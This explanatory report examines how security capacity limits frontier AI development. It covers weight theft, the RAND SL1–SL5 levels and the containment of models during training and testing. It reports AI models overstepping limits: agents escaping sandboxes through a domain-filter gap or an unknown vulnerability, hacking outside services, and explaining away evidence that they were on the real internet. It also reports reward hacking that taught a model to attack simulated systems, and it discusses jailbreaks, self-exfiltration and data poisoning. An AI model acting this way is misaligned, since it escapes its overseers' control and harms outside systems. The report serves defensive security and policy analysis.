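# Security capacity as a limit on the development and release of frontier AI models

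## What an AI lab has to secure

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time, and only a few companies, called labs, can build them. In the second half of 2026, two of the leading labs slowed their work because their security was not ready for the models they were making. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some training over the summer and paused again in September after its first security upgrades proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, halted some training for several weeks after incidents in July, according to Nolan (2026). It then moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect the model better against theft (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

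### From pretraining to release

A model of this kind is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights, and training adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. Anyone who copies the trained weights and has enough suitable computers can run the model without paying to develop it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

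Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text from a very large set of examples. Because it does nothing else yet, the lab's main concern is theft of the partly trained weights or the research behind them.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code or searching for information, so the lab confines the model to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in ability increasingly to post-training, the family of techniques that includes RL, and to extra computing power at the time of use. More of a model's development therefore takes place while it can take actions that do damage.

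The obvious danger in reinforcement learning is a flaw in the sandbox. In September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent (a model working through a task by itself) on search tasks, with its traffic routed to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the domain name filter and reached the live internet, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

Badly built training tasks are a less obvious danger. If a model can collect the reward by cheating, training teaches it to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 real RL environments that it knew to be open to cheating, then put the model through simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model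 before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Quality control of training tasks thus affects how heavily a lab must later rely on its sandbox. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use.

Testing takes place during and after training, and it poses security problems. To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, then run the model thousands of times on problems that reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles. Some of these tests run on other organisations' computers. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because an outside evaluator's environment was unintentionally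 left connected to the internet. Anthropic maintains that its internal security played no part in the incidents. That may well be right, but it also means that a lab's security has to cover systems that other organisations run.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, whether or not the lab ever releases it to the public. The model writes code and works near the lab's infrastructure, so an agent that goes wrong is already inside the lab. Anthropic's use of such agents had grown beyond the scale its older methods of controlling and monitoring access were designed for.

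When a lab releases a model, customers usually send requests to the lab's servers and get answers back, while the weights stay on those servers. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In both cases, strangers can use the model for their own purposes.

### Weight security, containment and misuse safeguards

Labs categorise security risks differently. Anthropic lists the theft of model weights and the risk that its own models hack their way out of its systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Together, the two lists give a lab three jobs: protecting weights from theft, stopping malicious users, and preventing unauthorised actions by its own models. These jobs need different engineering and fail in different ways.

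**Weight security** is the protection of model weights against theft, copying and tampering. The threat is a person or an organisation, such as an outside hacker, a spy service or a disloyal employee. The research organisation RAND grades a lab's defences by the strongest attacker they could stop, on a scale from amateurs (SL1) to the top operations of the most capable states (SL5). An early proposal, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, recommended "two-party control" for every system that develops, trains, hosts or deploys a frontier model. Under this arrangement, nobody has standing access to the critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague for it, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time.

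A theft of weights may leave no visible trace, because the original is still there. It is also the one failure that a lab cannot reverse. The closest comparison is with open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall these models after release. Their safeguards are also easier to remove, and people can use them without being monitored. The same is true of a stolen model, but the lab never chose to release it and may not know who has it.

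**Containment** means keeping a model that is in training or testing from reaching systems it was not given access to. The threat is the model itself, even when no person intends harm. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. Anthropic's preliminary reading of its own incidents is that its models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet after being told their surroundings were simulated, and that they were willing to do harm for the narrow goal of finishing the exercise.

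Alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, reduces how often a model attempts such intrusions, and containment is meant to stop the attempts that still occur. A containment failure is partly reversible because the lab owns the computers and can end the run, but someone else still has to clean up after the intrusion. It would be worse if a model copied its own weights to an outside machine, because the lab would then have lost them just as if a spy had taken them.

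**Misuse safeguards** stop users of a released model from getting help with serious harm. The lab trains the model to refuse, adds classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), and looks for suspicious patterns across accounts. Each layer misses some misuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, its new model Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

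A lab can respond to misuse by closing an account, tightening a classifier or switching off the whole service, but it cannot undo an attack that a user has already carried out or take back the answers its model has given. Those answers can be used for distillation, the training of a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. A rival that distils a model at industrial scale gets some of what it would get by stealing the weights.

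### What hacking ability changes

All three jobs existed before models could hack, but each is now harder because models can find flaws in software and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to the software's maker and have no fix yet. A University of California, Berkeley team found 15 zero-days with the leading models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that summer. Meserole traces a fairly steady trend through these results and argues that the abilities of the 2026 models should have surprised nobody.

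In expert-led tests, OpenAI's model Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together, so that just opening a file let it run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy, the first of its models to do so.

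A model that can find zero-days gives attackers a stronger reason to steal its weights. Anyone with a copy can use it privately to find them, without the lab monitoring what they do. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers.

A more basic difficulty with containment is that a sandbox is also software. A model that can break out of a hardened browser may be able to break out of the environment where the lab is testing it, and in the July incident OpenAI's models did escape a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability. The lab also can't tell how strong a sandbox it needs until it has tested the model, which it has to do inside a sandbox. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to begin by having the model look for a way out, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around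 the first.

A model that is better at hacking is not necessarily more inclined to escape. OpenAI planted tempting targets around some of its hardest hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra, the stronger hacker, never did. This result is encouraging, but the setting was simulated, and a lab still has to build its containment for the worst a model could do.

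A more skilled model is more useful to malicious users. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced agents in their operations. He expects small water, energy and healthcare operators to suffer most, because attacking them was often not worth a skilled person's time before AI could do the work. Safeguards against misuse are hard to design because defenders ask for much the same help as attackers. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

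The three demands can arise within days of each other. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's response: stronger protection and encryption of the weights, isolated test environments with restricted network access, and more testing of safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

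When Anthropic took stock in April, it found its exposure "growing faster than our defenses". The problem may ease by itself, because the skills that make a model dangerous also make it useful for finding a lab's own weak points. Anthropic already sets unreleased models to attack its sandboxes, and OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), expects models soon to drive most security work. Meserole adds that many of the necessary controls are ordinary good practice, though somebody still has to put them in place.

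### Security capacity as a limit

Security capacity is the staff, engineering time, computing power, facilities and know-how a lab has available for the three jobs. It is the limit on development when a lab could train or release a model but waits because one of the jobs is not done. For example, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

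Much of this capacity draws on the same staff and computing power as building models. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in an effort that began in April, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Rojas reported that by late November the company was moving more than 100 additional technical staff from pretraining, RL and inference (the running of finished models) to security, alignment and related work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A lab can therefore increase its security capacity fairly quickly by reassigning staff and computing power, but doing so slows development of its next model.

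A queue of work waiting to be secured is the clearest sign that a lab is short of security capacity, rather than just being careful. In August, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra workloads stood idle until engineers could move them into more secure environments, and the company gave priority to safety and alignment research. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

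Labs nonetheless set this limit themselves. Unlike a company short of chips, a company short of security can still train its model if it accepts the risk or lowers its standard. Amodei has said that no incident prompted the delay to January and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

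Some delays made in the name of safety have causes other than a lack of security capacity. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. That is at least as much a fault in the model as in the defences around it, and more security engineers might not have brought the release forward. Anthropic's January date is a mixed case because Amodei gave both alignment and the security of model weights as reasons for it.

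## Security levels and where the labs stand

The five security levels come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. By then, general security frameworks let each organisation set its own requirements, which is reasonable when a breach mainly hurts the organisation that suffers it. The theft of a frontier model could hurt many people outside the lab, so RAND wanted to give labs and governments a shared way to judge what a lab's defences could stop.

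### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorted attacks into five classes according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, which a lab reaches when its defences would probably stop attacks of that class.

| Level | Attacker to stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited training, several days | $1,000 |
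| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and spy services | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

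RAND also assumes that an attacker in the top class is a state with infrastructure and access built up over decades, and with powers such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Such a state already owns most of the tools it needs, so attacking one more lab costs far less than developing those tools did. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations of the SL4 class in a year, but only a handful of the SL5 class.

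Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A disgruntled employee has much less money and hacking skill than a crime group but starts with access to sensitive systems. RAND put the two at the same level because defending against either takes about the same investment.

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from labs, government and the security industry to decide which defences belong at each level. It listed 38 ways to attack a lab and estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each one against an average technology company. It put the chance of finding and using a single zero-day at no more than 20% for an amateur, 60–80% for a crime group and more than 80% for a leading state. The chance of getting a spy hired is at most 20% for most crime groups and more than 80% for a state that makes it a top priority. RAND assigns each defence to the lowest level at which the attack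 it counters has more than a 20% chance of success. These figures are rounded expert judgements, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

RAND's (2024) requirements for labs grow steeply from level to level. SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and commercial security products. At SL2, the lab applies industry best practice everywhere, keeps weights on servers rather than staff laptops, and has outsiders test its systems. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

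At SL3 the lab assumes that an attacker already has some unauthorised access. It reduces the number of people who can access the weights and has them work through a narrow software interface that makes copying hard. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The lab also runs an insider threat programme and protects the weights with two independent layers of defence.

SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. One example is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, far more than the text it produces. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte would take more than eleven days to leave, which gives the lab time to notice a theft. Some of the experts thought this limit extremely useful and cheap, but others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. SL4 also calls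 for four independent layers of defence and for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it.

At SL5, weights that are not serving customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody has unsupervised access, all hardware and software comes from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source, and there are eight independent layers of defence. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty is that customers need a model to be online, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

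The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and disagreed only about the details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Estimates of the labs' present security

Nobody certifies labs against the scale. RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance and said they were not a compliance regime, so any claim that a lab is "at SL3" is somebody's judgement.

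Outside estimates of the labs' security levels are available from 2024, 2025 and 2026. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the executive director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. The director had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. Thiergart (2025), in a May talk titled *Security*, put most labs at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that a few might have started on SL4 measures while some were much lower. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, with some measures that fit SL4 better.

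The three ratings are weak evidence for any trend, though at face value they imply that the labs gained less than one level in more than two years. Each is a different person's impression, and none of the three explained how they reached their rating. Thiergart prefaced the estimate by saying that labs' positions are "not publicly stated anywhere". All three were also arguing for more security spending, and Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5. Still, none of them thought that any lab had reached SL4 as a whole.

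Anthropic has disclosed more about its security than any other lab. In May 2025, it described measures to protect weights against non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data, two-party authorisation and control over the software on staff computers. The aim resembled SL3, but Anthropic's standard at that time did not cover insiders who could request access to the systems that process weights, and SL3 includes stopping insiders. Its 2026 policy does require protection against insiders, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that Anthropic lets only approved programs run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. SL4 also requires hardware limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic applies its limits in the network.

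OpenAI has published less. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds some evidence that it is taking similar steps. The stronger encryption and isolation that OpenAI announced for Astra in August 2026 also suggest this, but OpenAI did not tie these measures to a security level. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection between SL2 and SL4, depending on a model's abilities, but this does not show what protection Google has in place. Thiergart did not name the labs that lag behind.

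No lab publishes a full audit of its security, which is understandable because attackers would learn too much about its current protections. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals, omits some details partly for this reason, though all full-time employees and the board see the complete version. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic claims to have met its goals, but not how strong the resulting security is.

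Security incidents offer some independent evidence of where the labs stand. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos model before the company meant to announce it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic began its limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* interprets these lapses as signs of a low baseline of security. They were failures of configuration and supplier control, which RAND expects a lab to have dealt with by SL2. However, using a model through someone else's account is very different from copying its weights, and a lab may protect its weights much better than its website.

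A single security level obscures how uneven a lab's defenses are. RAND warned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, since an attacker needs only one way in. A lab with several SL4 measures but a few gaps at SL2 provides only SL1 security against an attacker who finds those gaps.

Perhaps the best evidence of where labs stand is what they have given up to improve security. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run to January, partly to improve weight security. The delay does not reveal Anthropic's security level, but it does suggest that the people who know its defences best thought them inadequate for the next model.

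### Two security events in autumn 2026

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. They reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Washington Post.

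Anthropic confirmed the intrusion and said that it had not touched model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. In its draft report, Cathedral called the findings evidence of a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosed what it did. Cathedral responded that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post. He thought that the problem was real and common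 to many companies, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The intrusion is mixed evidence about weight security. Anthropic's own software withstood several days of attack, if the company's account is right, and nothing public suggests a path from the sales systems to the weights. Yet RAND treats an attack through a supplier as a step towards the weights, because an intruder who knows who works on what, and what they are discussing, can more easily deceive an employee. RAND's budgets also assume human labour, and here a small company with AI agents needed less time than the "several days" allowed to an amateur. A few days of failed attacks on Anthropic's core systems do not show how well those systems would withstand 100 people working for a year.

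The other event involved an insider. On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

A device that records a meeting cannot carry off terabytes of model weights, but it can capture conversations, which may also be worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the RAND scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, and a rival who learns such a method saves that time. Ideas of this kind fit into a short conversation, so eavesdropping, a minor step in stealing weights,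 becomes a main threat. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about people, including employees who reveal things by accident. A lab that protects its weights well can still protect its ideas poorly. Cathedral's access to chats about advanced models exposed the same kind of weakness.

### Whether the labs need SL5

Critics argue that the labs are building models they cannot protect from theft by a leading state. In their view, frontier models are becoming valuable enough for such a state to make stealing them a top priority. Only SL5 could plausibly withstand such an operation, and the labs plan for SL3 or SL4.

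The claim about the labs' plans is well supported. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the policy, cites RAND's verdict that the strongest protection against states is "currently not possible". In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo grants that companies have strong reasons to protect their property but argues that market forces won't be enough. One reason, according to the director of Palisade Research, is that a lab that spends heavily on SL5 falls behind competitors that don't. The estimate in that talk is that existing incentives might get some labs to SL4 but no further.

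The claim that states would make theft a top priority is harder to establish. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral. No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading lab's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has. State-backed intruders usually go unnoticed for years, and many national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

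People also disagree about which models would justify SL5. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, set the threshold at AI that speeds up AI research more than fivefold. A state that stole such a model would gain a research workforce. States would have a reason to steal a model before then if it could find zero-days, which intelligence services already spend heavily to obtain.

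A stolen model loses value quickly because competitors will release products with the same abilities. A state whose own labs are close to the frontier also gains less from theft than one whose labs are far behind. Both points weaken the case for SL5 for models that a lab already sells to the public, but they do little to weaken it for the strongest unreleased models, where the lead is greatest and the safeguards are often switched off for testing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore proposes that labs protect their riskier internal models first, at minimum against SL4-class attackers. That minimum is probably a concession to what labs can manage soon.

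Those models probably need SL5 now or will need it soon. The parts of an SL5 facility with the longest lead times take years to plan and build, so a lab that waits for proof that it needs SL5 will start too late.

Security below SL5 still helps, because most attackers are not leading states pursuing a top priority. Suppose ten groups each try once to steal a model, and each has a 20% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If better security cuts each group's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 40%. These numbers are invented and real attempts are not independent, but modest improvements clearly reduce the overall risk when there are many attackers.

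The value of this protection depends on the harm in question. SL3 and SL4 provide most of what is needed to keep a model from criminals and terrorists, because a leading state that steals it has its own reasons not to share it with them. Stopping weaker attackers does little to prevent a rival state from catching up in AI, since that state needs only one successful theft. Thiergart hopes labs can at least make thefts by such states much more expensive.

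The measures RAND lists for each level may also be getting less effective. RAND defined each level by the attacker it stops, but its measures reflect what attackers could do in 2024. At the time, it gave crime groups only a 20–40% chance of having zero-days at scale, and leading states 60% or more. AI models that find zero-days narrow that difference. A lab that had all the SL3 measures in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer be able to stop a well-equipped crime group.

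### Sabotage and the model as an insider

RAND limited its report to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It left out attacks that alter or disable a model, though it acknowledged that these matter. Meeting one of its security levels therefore does not show that a lab is protected against sabotage.

Some of the strongest defences against theft do nothing to prevent sabotage. Limits on outgoing data help prevent theft because model weights are huge, but a saboteur needs to send only a little data in, and a lab has to bring in large amounts of data to train a model. Thiergart expects the temptation to sabotage rivals to grow as AI takes over more AI research. If two countries are evenly matched and progress is fast, a few weeks of damage could decide which one leads. Subtle sabotage might make a model only slightly worse, and the lab could waste months before it suspected an attack. Thiergart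 therefore thinks labs need strong security even if China catches up and has little left to steal.

The scale is less suited to threats from the model itself. RAND's insider is a person with a lot of access but limited hacking skill. A cyber-capable model working inside a lab can have both access and expert skill, and can run as many copies at once, a combination that none of the five classes describes. The models that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 used a previously unknown vulnerability. RAND's table lists this as difficult for anyone below a professional crime group.

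Brass-Gershovich and colleagues begin to fill this gap by describing two risks from models that labs already use every day. An internal coding assistant with broad access might show employees information that the lab meant to keep from them. An attacker could also poison a model's training data so that the model later collects secrets and sends them out.

Many of the measures on RAND's list would hinder a misbehaving model as well as a thief. A cap on outgoing data slows a model that tries to copy its own weights, and a rule that two people must approve a sensitive action stops an agent from taking it alone. The overlap ends where a model needs access to be useful. A lab can keep nearly all of its staff away from the weights, but it has to give an agent tools to train it, and access to the code to get code from it. Thiergart thinks that no containment will hold a superhuman AI indefinitely,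 but that strong containment is still worth building because it gives researchers time to find something better.

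## What it takes to raise security, and how long

A lab can introduce some protections for its model weights fairly quickly, but others depend on buildings and chips that take years to make.

### People, chips and networks

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to the weights. An attacker can bribe, threaten or deceive anyone with standing access, meaning access that does not expire. RAND points out that a recruiter can invent a cause to suit the target, such as claiming to want to slow AI down when approaching an employee who thinks it is moving too fast. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better tools make it more practical, because most work on a model requires running it rather than reading the raw weights.

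Two-party control, in which a colleague has to approve each request for access, protects against a single stolen account or a single disloyal employee. The system described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also requires a physical security key, and its permissions soon expire, so the security team has less access to monitor. Waiting for approval causes delays, which matter most in an emergency, and the rule fails if the two people collude. For SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for at least one of the two to come from a small group of closely vetted custodians.

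Labs can encrypt stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. An intruder who controls the surrounding computer may be able to read them then. Confidential computing, or encryption in use, decrypts the weights only inside protected hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. The chip can also prove which software it is running before anyone sends it the weights. An Anthropic white paper describes how the same technique can protect users' data.

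RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Commercial chips still fell short of SL5 in March 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers do not aim to defend against physical attacks.

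Under the SL5 draft, a lab cuts its research network off from the outside so that intruders can't reach the weights over the internet. Within that network, it keeps the weights in smaller "weight enclaves", where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and anything too large for its data limit must leave on encrypted drives. This could prevent labs from training one model across several sites, as they do now. One workaround, which Thiergart and colleagues call speculative, is to carry updates between sites once a day.

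Full isolation is impossible for a model that serves the public. As a partial solution, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 data centre that only runs finished models. It relies on strict separation between parts of the system and on data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only. RAND believes that companies could build such a centre today with proven technology, a more optimistic view than in 2024, when it judged SL5 out of reach. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab could store and run a dangerous model there, but it could hardly develop the next one because the software is fixed.

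### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting outgoing data makes model weights harder to steal because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to leave. The limit works however the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

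The delay is useful only if someone is monitoring for the transfer. Suppose that monitoring has a 20% chance of detecting it each day (an invented figure). A thief would then have about an 8% chance (0.8^11.6) of finishing an 11.6-day transfer undetected, compared with 64% for a two-day transfer. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink weights considerably before sending them, which would shorten the transfer, so a lab should set its limit with a wide margin.

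How much a limit on outgoing data disrupts a developer's work depends on how much legitimate data has to leave. One megabyte of plain text is roughly 170,000 English words. If a model writes 50 words a second for each user, a limit of one megabyte a second allows about 3,400 answers at a time, which is plenty for a research team but far too few for a popular product. This may explain part of the disagreement among RAND's experts over whether such limits are cheap or ruinous.

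Labs can lower the limit on outgoing data without cutting off users. Text generally compresses better than weights, so a lab that compresses its answers can set a tighter limit with little effect on customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests keeping the strongest model behind a weaker one. The strong model sends very short answers to questions, and the weaker one writes the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves the server to an incoming request, which makes it harder for an intruder to send data out unprompted.

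Anthropic had a preliminary version of these limits in place by May 2025 and described them as the more experimental part of its programme. To set the limits, its engineers had to trace how data left the company's systems, which also helped them detect intrusions. Anthropic expected the limits to become strict enough over time that theft would be very difficult to complete before it was detected. It also saw the limits as preparation for isolated networks, which it might eventually need.

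### Work that has to start years ahead

The first version of the SL5 standard covers only requirements with long lead times. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants labs to have the option of running at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, though it does not expect them to do so now. It also wants them to be able to switch within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they already have the buildings, chips and vetted staff.

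The building rules follow US government standards for rooms where staff handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, normally without windows. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals from which a capable state can extract information, so the shell has to block radio waves and the power supply has to be filtered. The racks that process the weights need further shielding that cuts the power of most escaping signals by a factor of ten billion. Every entrance has a pair of interlocking doors.

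Adding all this to a data centre already in operation would be slow and disruptive. IAPS's policy paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security is simpler and cheaper to include in the original design, and that some features cannot be added later. But delaying a new site is also expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A lab racing its competitors therefore has a strong reason to open the site first and add shielding later.

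Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes a national effort lasting two to three years. The effort would begin with small pilot sites that can run models but not pretrain them. These sites would test the technology and could also house a model in an emergency, if it turns out after training to need the strongest protection.

A lab that wants specific security features in its chips must negotiate for them while the maker is still planning the chip. The SL5 draft calls for chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt the links between them and resist tampering. Chip makers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Later, a lab can only choose among the protections that existing products have. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that some measures, including secure hardware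 for encrypted weights and completely isolated networks, could take five years.

Building the organisation also takes time. The draft sorts jobs into five tiers by access to the weights and other critical systems. Everyone fills in a long background disclosure modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and the lab interviews both the candidates for the top two tiers and their references. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A site that runs day and night needs many such people before it can open.

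Money may not solve the vetting problem, because a private company can use only the records it may lawfully see. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that vetting based on these records is enough against a leading state. The alternatives are classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation, none of which a lab controls. Privacy laws in California and Illinois also leave it unclear how closely a lab may monitor its staff.

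Nobody can say how long it will take to defend against poisoned data, because no adequate method exists yet. Outside data may contain material planted to corrupt a model, so the draft requires labs to hold it in a separate area until they have screened it. But current detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and Thiergart and colleagues think research breakthroughs are needed.

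A lab that starts building now may build the wrong thing, because the draft is version 0.1 and leaves open how strong the rack shielding must be and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. This uncertainty favors beginning with pilot sites and chip negotiations, which commit less money, but it is a weak reason to wait for the final version. RAND normally advises labs to put one level's measures properly in place before investing in the next, but says a lab that must climb several levels within a few years may need to start the slow measures of the higher levels at the same time.

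### How long a model has to wait

Three numbers determine how long a lab has to hold up a model for a security upgrade. L is the number of months the upgrade takes from start to finish, h is the number of months since the lab began it, and C is the number of months until the model reaches the threshold, the level of ability at which it needs the upgrade. The upgrade will be ready in L − h months. The lab can keep developing the model for C of those months, so:

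forced wait = max(0, L − h − C)

Suppose a lab began a 24-month security upgrade 6 months ago, and its model will reach the threshold in 8 months. The lab will then have to wait 24 − 6 − 8 = 10 months for the upgrade to finish. It would have avoided the wait by starting the upgrade 10 months earlier.

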